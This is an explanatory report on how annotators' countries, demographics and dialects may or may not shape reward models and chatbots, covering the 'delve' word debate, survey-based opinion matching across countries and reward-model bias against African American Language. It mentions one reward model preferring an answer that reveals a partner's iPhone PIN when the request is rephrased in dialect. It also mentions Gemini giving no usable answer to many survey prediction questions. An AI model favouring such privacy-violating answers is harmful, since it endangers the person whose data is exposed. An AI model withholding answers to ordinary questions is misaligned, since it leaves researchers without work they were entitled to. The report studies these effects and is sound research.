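| Comparison | Quality | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | toxicity | −0.035 |
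| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of annotators did affect the finished models. But how the researchers handled disagreement among annotators made more than twice as much difference as whether they used women's or men's ratings. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on only the majority rating for each answer reduced it by 0.158.

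The scores don't show that each model learned the values of its group. GPT-4o-mini applied its own standard of emotional awareness, so a model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower because those participants understood emotional awareness differently. The ethnicity test also included only 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate models for each country. Since the German and American ratings were so similar, such models would probably have differed little in overall strictness, though they might still have differed on particular answers.

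*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on labels from different groups of annotators can differ without reflecting those groups. Its 1,000 annotators judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of two comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as one religion instead of another. The researchers combined these labels with those from an earlier study and trained BERT classifiers on the labels of one annotator group at a time. BERT is an older and much smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots.

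The classifiers trained on different groups differed significantly by gender, race and age when tested on everyone's labels. But they often predicted another group better than their own. The table gives their accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%:

| Classifier trained on labels from | Tested on White annotators | Tested on non-White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators | 66.5% | 58.4% |
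| Non-White annotators | 58.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained on non-White annotators' labels predicted both groups worse than the other classifier did. If training had mainly passed on each group's views, it should have predicted non-White annotators better. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the number of labels and the amount of disagreement within each group may partly explain the result. A comparison between countries would have the same problem if one country supplied more labels or had more careful annotators.

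The classifiers also learned from annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, since most of the earlier data contained only those guesses. Younger and older annotators differed significantly in both their own opinions and their guesses, but in opposite directions, so the wording of the question mattered. A reward model trained on guesses about what other people want could get the difference between two groups backwards. This is a risk whenever annotators try to predict a client's preferences.

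### What a test of countries would need

In research on hate speech, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly chosen groups of annotators. Culturally close countries agreed more than the random groups, while culturally distant ones agreed significantly less. The random groups show how much disagreement to expect from chance and individual taste, so extra disagreement between countries is better evidence of a country effect.

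The same approach would work for reward models. A company could train one on Filipino annotators' labels and another on Americans' labels for the same pairs, under the same guidelines, and train others on labels from randomly mixed groups of the same size. If the Filipino and American models disagreed with each other no more often than the mixed models did, swapping one country's annotators for the other's would have no detectable effect on the scores.

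The company would need to compare the models' choices on individual pairs as well as their average accuracy. It would also need to check where its annotators really live, because borrowed accounts would make the two reward models look more alike than they should.

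## Did annotators' English give chatbots words such as "delve"?

Annotators may have contributed to chatbots' use of words such as "delve", but nobody has shown that the countries they came from had any effect. People who judge answers may slightly prefer texts with words like "underscore", and training can enlarge a slight preference. The popular claim that chatbots write "delve" because Africans rated their answers goes further than this.

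In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. They identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "showcasing", that had spiked for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused. They also had ChatGPT-3.5 write roughly 10,000 abstracts, in which "delves" appeared 183 times per million words.

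### The claim and the replies

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had received a proposal containing "delve" and that the word was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians objected, and TheCable collected replies from 8 and 9 April, including one that called the word normal in Nigeria. The Nigerian author Elnathan John, quoted by Pulse Nigeria, complained that people forced to speak colonial languages better than those languages' owners were now hearing that nobody used "delve" in real life.

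About a week later, The Guardian's Alex Hern proposed an explanation. Companies such as OpenAI outsource annotation to African countries where wages are low and many people have excellent English. If "delve" is ordinary in the business English of those countries, annotators there may favour answers that contain it, and ChatGPT may learn to write as they do. The software developer Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory". The Nigerian replies to Graham are evidence of how people use the word, but not of who trained ChatGPT.

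The Kenyan writer Olang agrees that ChatGPT sounds like educated Kenyans but gives a different reason. Kenyan schools drilled pupils for a composition exam that rewarded "wow words", balanced sentences and neat conclusions, a style inherited from British rule. Language models learned from books, academic papers and legal documents written in a similarly formal style. If Olang is right, ChatGPT and educated Kenyans sound alike because they learned from similar kinds of text, and annotators need not have played any part.

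Hern's explanation also requires that African annotators compared ChatGPT's answers, and the surviving records contain little evidence that they did. Only one InstructGPT annotator is known to have been African, and the Kenyans at Sama labelled toxic text rather than comparing answers. But many annotators' nationalities are unknown, and OpenAI has published no survey of ChatGPT's annotators.

### How common is "delve" in Nigerian English?

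Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections of text for different national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. But most of the collections hold only about a million words, so a rare word could be several times more common in one country without the difference being clear.

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" four times as often in a sample of written Nigerian English (five times in about 400,000 words) as in one of American English (22 times in about 7 million words). With only five Nigerian instances, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to about 11. The two collections also contain different kinds of writing.

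Nigerians may well be right that they use "delve" more than Americans do. But the Nigerian rate is only about 12 per million words, while ChatGPT-3.5 used "delve", "delves" and "delved" about 209 times per million words in its abstracts. Some of that gap must come from genre, but if ChatGPT picked up the word from annotators, training probably greatly amplified their habits.

### The first experiment, in India

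Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific to see whether they preferred abstracts with the overused words. Each test pair consisted of two abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In 15 of the 30 test pairs, the abstract with the words had a form of "delve" in its first sentence. Each person judged five test pairs, mixed in with ten pairs in which neither abstract contained the words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of test pairs remained.

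When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the abstract without the overused words about 58% of the time, a statistically significant preference. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the words about 52% of the time, but with a sample this small, the difference from an even split could be chance. Across all the test pairs, participants showed no significant preference.

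The participants' dislike of "delve" is weak evidence about the annotators who trained the first ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew the word's reputation as a sign of AI writing, which it didn't have before ChatGPT's release. The test pairs were also flawed. ChatGPT had to include the words whether or not they fitted, so an abstract might contain "surpasses" when nothing in the paper surpassed anything. The second group of pairs wasn't free of "delve", since one published example ends with a sentence about "delving into" a mechanism.

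### The second experiment, mostly in Africa

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a different method to choose which words to study. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the version Meta had trained further to be an assistant. Each version wrote more than 2 million words of continuations.

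| Word | Uses per million, base model | Uses per million, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact increases are unreliable, because 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" is probably there by accident, since a few of the abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had.

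Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text containing such words. They had the trained Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and scored each abstract by how many of the favoured words it used, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. Before pairing the abstracts, they discarded any that contained one of the 21 words from their first study, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself. They then paired the highest-scoring abstract on each topic with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The abstracts in each pair were almost equally long, averaging 105 and 104 words.

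The researchers recruited 400 people from countries where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. They excluded nearly half for failing attention checks, answering too quickly or leaving too many pairs unrated. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

This result is less certain than the main test's p < 0.01 suggests, because that test treated all the ratings as independent, although one person could supply 20 of them. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but its highly significant result came from testing whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly lie between 49.3% and 55.5%.

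The word "nuanced" went against the trend. When the higher-scoring abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, as "delve" had. Participants thus tended not to choose abstracts with the word whose use had risen most in Llama, although preferences like theirs are supposed to explain that rise. Llama's annotators may have felt differently if they worked before the word became suspect.

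### How far could a 52.4% preference grow?

A 52.4% share corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. In the idealised formula for penalised training, the odds of the chatbot writing the preferred abstract instead of the other are multiplied by exp(0.096 / β). The table also shows the ends of the plausible range:

| Share choosing the abstract with more of the words | Score gap | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.02 |
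|---|---|---|---|
| 49.3% | −0.03 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6 | about 120 |
| 55.5% | 0.22 | 9 | over 60,000 |

If the starting model wrote both abstracts equally often, training on a 52.4% preference would raise the preferred abstract's share of the output to 72% at β = 0.1 and to 99% at β = 0.02. A preference that annotators would hardly notice could therefore change a chatbot's style. But if the true preference were 49.3%, training would make the words rarer.

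"Underscore" increased about 29-fold in Llama. A gap of 0.096 would produce that increase only if β were about 0.03 and the whole preference were for that one word. The abstracts in the experiment differed in many words, so each word probably accounts for only part of the gap.

Real training would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment compared abstracts picked from hundreds for their extreme use of these words, and two ordinary answers differ much less in this respect. The reward model also has to detect the preference, and distinguishing a 52.4% preference from an even split takes about 1,700 independent comparisons in which little else differs. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and tone. Finally, training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution.

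In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) cite research in which small biases in preference data caused disproportionately large changes in a model's style and formatting.

### Would Americans have chosen differently?

The 2025 experiment provides some evidence that annotators may favour such words, but none that geography is the reason, because it had no comparison group from richer English-speaking countries. If people in Ohio also chose the abstracts with more of the words 52.4% of the time, moving the work there from Lagos would not reduce the preference for them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52.4% in one country and 50% in another, researchers would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each.

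Chooi tried to isolate the effect of annotators' location by comparing two Meta models, Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, Scale AI closed Remotasks in Nigeria. If Meta was using Scale AI's Nigerian workers, which Chooi considers highly likely but Meta has not confirmed, only Llama 2 should show their influence.

Chooi compared how often two-word sequences appeared in the models' answers and in Nigerian and American texts. Chooi's distance measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no sequences.

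| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Both chat models ended up further from both Nigerian and American English than their base models were, although Chooi concludes that training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 moved away from American English more than from Nigerian English, and Llama 3.1 did the opposite. The differences are only a few thousandths, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary with other prompts.

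The clearest stylistic change was in contractions. The Llama 2 chat model tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". This fits Nigerians' preference for formal written English, but it would also fit a change in Meta's guidelines or example answers towards a friendlier tone.

The results for "delve" itself don't favour Hern's explanation. The word appeared 7 times in the Llama 2 chat model's answers and 12 times in a similar amount of text from Llama 3.1, the model that supposedly had no Nigerian annotators. These counts are too small to rule out his explanation, and Chooi draws no strong conclusion from them.

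### Other explanations

Annotators' preference for words such as "delve" may come from the job itself. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried annotators who skim unfamiliar text treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality, which could happen in any country. Their experiment may have understated this effect because it paid about $15 an hour and excluded the fastest readers.

Age could matter too. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT. Such gradual changes are normal. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* notes that "explore" has been gaining on "investigate" in PubMed for about 25 years. If younger people everywhere like the newer vocabulary, young American annotators would pass it on as readily as young Kenyan ones.

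Another possible source is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions in six model families and found that the assistant versions used words such as "furthermore" and "crucial" more often. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. Instruction tuning on example answers full of "furthermore", whether written by people or models, could produce the same shift without anyone comparing two answers.

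Some of the overuse may begin in the base model. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, found no significant difference in overall style between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The highest rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. But four pairs are too few to show that later training has no effect. Average overuse rose about thirteenfold in one pair, and the result was still not significant. Llama 3.1 8B also dates from 2024, so it could have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT's writing on the web.

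African business English also can't explain every word that chatbots overuse. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that the words overused by the most models include "flickered", "muttered" and "grinned", which sound more like fiction than office emails. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of 34 languages. An English dialect would not obviously cause that in Turkish or Chinese, although Juzek suggests that preferences learned from mostly English feedback might carry over into other languages.

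Newer models can also learn their vocabulary from older ones. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that a language model judged half of the preference pairs for OLMo 3, an openly documented model family. If that judge favors responses containing "delve", the new model can pick up the word without any annotator choosing it. This could explain how the word spread to models after ChatGPT, but not how ChatGPT acquired it.

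## Whose opinions and whose English do trained models favour?

Trained chatbots tend to give answers closer to American opinion than to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan or China, and they understand American English better than Indian or Nigerian English. If models simply adopted their annotators' national values, those trained on labels from the Philippines or Kenya should favour opinion in those countries instead. No published study appears to have found a model that does, but the test is incomplete because companies rarely reveal where a model's annotators lived.

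### Seven countries, before and after training

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine models at successive stages of training: two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and four chatbots that had also gone through preference training.

The researchers used 245 survey questions on politics, religion and other contentious subjects. People in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had answered all of them. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each option and measured how similar this spread was to the spread of answers in each country. They then calculated how much closer the model was to Americans than to people in the other six countries. This table gives the results for Llama 2, in percentage points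 of similarity:

| Compared with | Llama 2, base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 closer to Americans | 4.5 closer to Americans |
| China | 1.4 closer to Americans | 3.1 closer to Americans |
| Nigeria | 2.5 closer to Nigerians | 3.5 closer to Americans |

The other chatbots followed the same pattern. Both base models gave answers closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, while all four chatbots gave answers closer to those of Americans. Training hardly changed the comparisons with Germany, Australia and Brazil. The shifts are modest. They are also relative, so a chatbot can end up closer to Americans than to Nigerians even if training moved its answers away from both.

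Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for the other three chatbots, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, so their results are not direct evidence about annotators. They show that a model can move towards American opinion when no person has chosen between its answers, although people helped to train GPT-4 and wrote some of the example answers.

Llama 2 Chat is a better test if Chooi's unconfirmed view is right and Nigerians labelled some of Meta's data for it. Its answers would then have moved from the Nigerian side to the American side even though Nigerians helped train it, the opposite of what direct transfer predicts. But Meta's guidelines could have overridden the annotators' opinions. Meta also never released the version of Llama 2 that had only supervised fine-tuning, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell which stage caused the shift.

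### When the annotators' country is known

The survey questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They tested an Anthropic model and found its answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

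This resemblance may be direct transfer from the annotators, since North Americans gave most of the feedback that trained the model to be helpful, but it could also come from the base model's training text, which was mostly English. The researchers also varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. If North American annotators had pulled the model towards their own views, more training on their choices should have strengthened the resemblance. The researchers mention this result only in a footnote, without figures, so it is useful but tentative evidence.

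OpenAI's early models are a different test case because many of the known InstructGPT annotators came from outside the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 questions in American opinion polls, and used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. The scores below are for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

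| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The trained model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, but its match with liberals and the wealthy fell least. People often cite this study as evidence that human feedback made models liberal, which is slightly different from what the table shows. The matches worsened partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, while real groups are divided. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would do. RLHF can turn a moderate preference into a near certainty in a similar way.

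OpenAI's feedback-trained models expressed opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. Santurkar and colleagues note that this fits the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young graduates. They also found that the models poorly matched Americans aged 65 and over, an age group that included hardly any of the annotators. The annotators' backgrounds fit the results on religion less well. The models matched Muslim Americans relatively poorly, although four of the 18 annotators who gave a nationality came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country.

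These results don't establish where the leaning came from. The researchers warn against inferring who the annotators were from the models' opinions, since OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models. All 60 comparison groups were American, so the study could not have detected a lean towards opinions held in the Philippines. The AI21 model trained with human feedback still resembled the base models, which suggests that such training doesn't always shift opinions in the same direction.

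### Opinions in reward models

Reward models are trained directly on annotators' labels, so any values that the annotators pass on should be easier to find in these models than in chatbots.

Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and answered each one with 181 different countries. They then averaged each country's rank across the questions, reversing the order for negative ones such as which country people never want to visit.

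The polling company Gallup asked Americans in 2017 and 2023 how favourably they saw 19 of these countries. The reward model's ranking closely matched the Americans' ranking, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023 (1 would mean an identical order). Britain, Canada and Japan came top and North Korea came last.

GPT-4 produced the labels behind this reward model, so the match doesn't show that American annotators passed on their views. The match may not even be specific to American opinion, since people in many countries would probably rank Canada above North Korea, and the researchers didn't compare the model's rankings with polls from other countries. Across all 181 countries, the reward model rated Morocco among the highest, along with the United States, Slovenia and New Zealand.

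The Starling chatbot's ranking of countries was close to that of its base model, Mistral, and correlated poorly with that of its own reward model. The researchers estimated a chatbot's ranking from the probability it assigned to each completed sentence. This method may have missed some of the reward model's influence, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common the country's name is. The researchers suggest that questions about countries seldom came up during preference training, so the reward model had little chance to change the answers. If this explanation is right, a reward model can reflect annotators' views on a subject without passing them to the chatbot, because the training prompts don't include that subject.

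The results of studies on political opinion in reward models are hard to reconcile. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The left lean was strong on climate change, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

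The researchers then trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four collections of facts and base models of three sizes. They removed the few items with explicitly political content. The reward models still leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations. The labels recorded only whether a statement was correct, so a reward model's political lean does not prove that its annotators shared it.

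Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording caused the lean, for example because false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. A simple model based only on short sequences of words reproduced the lean for one of the four collections but not clearly for the others. They did not determine the cause. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, although the researchers asked it to keep the style and length similar and audited the results.

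*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found almost the opposite political picture. The study had seven public reward models score each possible answer to the OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into percentages. The models best matched Americans from the South with little formal education. The order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group barely improved the match with that group.

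Both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. How the scores were converted may explain part of it. If 80% of one group and 45% of another answer yes to a question, a reward model that scores yes and no equally will look closer to the second group, even though it has no leaning. Several of the models in Elle's study seem to have judged content poorly. In a separate test of stereotypes, three of the seven were about as likely to give the top score to an irrelevant sentence as to a sensible one.

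### American, Indian and Nigerian English

Opinions are only one way in which a model can favour a country. It can also understand some people's English better than others'.

Ryan and colleagues tested this with transcripts of a guessing game that Americans, Indians and Nigerians had played in English. One player hints at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the models for the word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning produced two improved versions, Mistral SFT and OpenChat, which gained the following number of percentage points:

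| Speakers | Gain, Mistral SFT | Gain, OpenChat |
|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 15.2 | 20.3 |

Everyone benefited, but Americans benefited most. Across the models, the gap between the best- and worst-served speakers grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. However, the base model's accuracy was only 8%, so it may have been too weak at the game for any difference to appear.

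Preference training made little further difference. It significantly raised Zephyr's accuracy for Americans but didn't significantly change Starling's for any group. Most of the gap therefore arose when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on GPT-4's preferences. The game measures how well a model understands Nigerian English, not whether it writes words such as "delve".

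The language of the examples can matter more than the nationality of the people who judge them. On a test of finding answers in short passages, all four chatbots did worse in Bengali than their base models. Tülu's fine-tuning data contained 71 Bengali examples among about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. Hiring Bangladeshi annotators, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, wouldn't fill this gap if they worked only on English text.

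Reward models also treat American varieties of English differently. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied African American Language, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a rule-based program to convert the prompts and answers from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after the conversion. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

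In one case, the reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal when a user asked, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 models also scored the original answers in mainstream English higher than the converted ones, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training with such a reward model would push a chatbot to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. Some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used African American Language than if it used standard English.

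The bias against the dialect itself is less certain than these results suggest, because it didn't appear consistently in text written by people. The researchers also used the reward models to score 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly social media posts with a mainstream version of each. Six reward models favoured the mainstream versions, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. The conversion program behind the earlier results may have produced awkward sentences that any reader would mark down. But reward models are rarely given social media posts without a prompt, so the human-written test was unusual too.

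The researchers suggest that the drop in accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American Language in preference data. If so, a company could hire many Black annotators and still see the same drop, because the annotators would be judging answers written in mainstream English.

### Which countries do current models resemble?

Newer models' opinions still most resemble those of Americans. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1's answers were most similar to those from the United States (0.897 out of 1) and Chile (0.895), and least similar to those from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to those from China, although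 a Chinese company developed the model, so a developer's home country doesn't determine whose opinions its model resembles.

Some of these matches mean little, because a country whose opinions lie near the world average will look close to many models. Liu and colleagues checked for this by averaging the answers of all the countries and measuring how well that average matched each country. The average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model was not particularly close to them. DeepSeek-R1 matched some developed countries better than the average did, but it matched most other countries less well, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

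Models may not closely match the values of any country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents on ten scales for values such as tradition, power and self-direction. Most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other, a distance of 0.484. The models also clustered tightly, and about half of a representative sample of 21 varied less in their answers than the people of any single country.

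A model's answers can therefore be closer to American opinion than to any other country's and still differ greatly from it. The Anthropic model in the GlobalOpinionQA study gave a 1.35% probability to the view that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy. Among human respondents, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians held that view. If annotators had simply passed on their own opinions, the model's figure should have been far higher, whatever country they came from.

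### Why a survey match is weak evidence

The result can depend on how researchers put the question. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered 13 combinations of language and country, including English in Kenya. Each model answered under four conditions: the question in the local language with no mention of a country, a note that the user was from the country, an instruction to answer as a person from there, and a request to predict such a person's answer.

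GPT-5.4's average distance from people's real answers was 0.34 in the first situation and 0.27 in the last. Claude's distance hardly changed between the three versions that named a country. Kenya was among the countries where asking for a prediction brought the models' answers noticeably closer to public opinion. The models could reproduce Kenyan views to some extent, but their default answers did not reflect them. This is further evidence against the idea that chatbots have absorbed Kenyan values.

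Refusals complicate the comparison. Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions, so the researchers could score only the rest.

Researchers also disagree about whether the language of the question matters. Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of their comparisons. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it made the match slightly worse on average for three of their four models, and Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found no clear benefit for Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The studies used different methods. Liu's team gave the models worked examples and asked them to state what percentage would choose each option, while Durmus's team read the probabilities directly from the model.

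When a model's answers shift towards a country's opinions, they may reflect a stereotype of that country. When the Anthropic researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable".

How a chatbot chooses its words can change the conclusion about whose opinions it shares. It can always choose the most probable next word, or draw at random from the probable ones. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried both methods with four small models, asking them to explain their reasoning before answering. With random draws, a Mistral model's answers were 0.022 away from American opinion, about as close as one Western country is to another. When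 it always chose the most probable word, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

These studies usually compare one question at a time, which doesn't show which opinions tend to go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far such patterns in the models' answers differed from those in national surveys. On this measure, any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the Mistral setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' was 1.62 away from them. Its average opinions were therefore roughly right, but it combined them in ways that real Americans rarely do.

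When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options or changed the worked examples, each model's pattern of matches across countries stayed almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.966. But this stability within one method doesn't help much if another reasonable method gives a different answer.

Even a perfectly reliable match between a model and a group of people would not show what caused it. American annotators could make a chatbot sound American, but so could English-language training text, labels from GPT-4, or Filipino annotators who carefully follow guidelines written in San Francisco.

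The absence of a match is just as hard to interpret. Annotators mostly compare answers to practical requests, while the World Values Survey covers views on God, democracy and the family. If Filipino annotators had taught a chatbot to apologise more when it declines an invitation, users would notice the effect every day, but none of these surveys would detect it.

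## How much comes from the base model and from labels written by AI?

Two reward models trained on identical labels can score the same answers differently if they started from different language models. Language models also produce many of the preference labels. The largest companies don't publish the share, but for some openly documented models it is half or more.

### "Freedom" or "love"

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may keep some of that model's leanings after training on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten reward models near the top of a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked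 for the worst thing instead.

The answers came from word lists that psychologists use to study values. Some words concern agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"). Others concern communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the greatest thing, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words.

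The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random Llama-based ranking of agency words would be higher than a random Gemma-based one about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words than agency words, on average 3.7 compared with 2.3, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

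The results for a second list, of moral concepts, were less consistent. Words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models both as the best thing and as the worst thing. A consistent value should not produce that pattern, so some of the differences on this list probably have another cause.

Christian and colleagues found the agency and communion split in the underlying language models too, including versions that had only learned from text. They also turned round the formula for the ideal result of penalised training:

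implied reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

This gives the reward that would have turned one model into another. For turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward as an answer to what the greatest thing is, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. The researchers gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use, because otherwise nonsense dominated the list. "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with the models' size.

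### The same labels on different models

Public reward models can differ in their training data as well as their base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps to see how the scores changed.

With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed only until about a third of the way through. The labels did bring the two models' scores closer together. The Gemma-based model began to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one began to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

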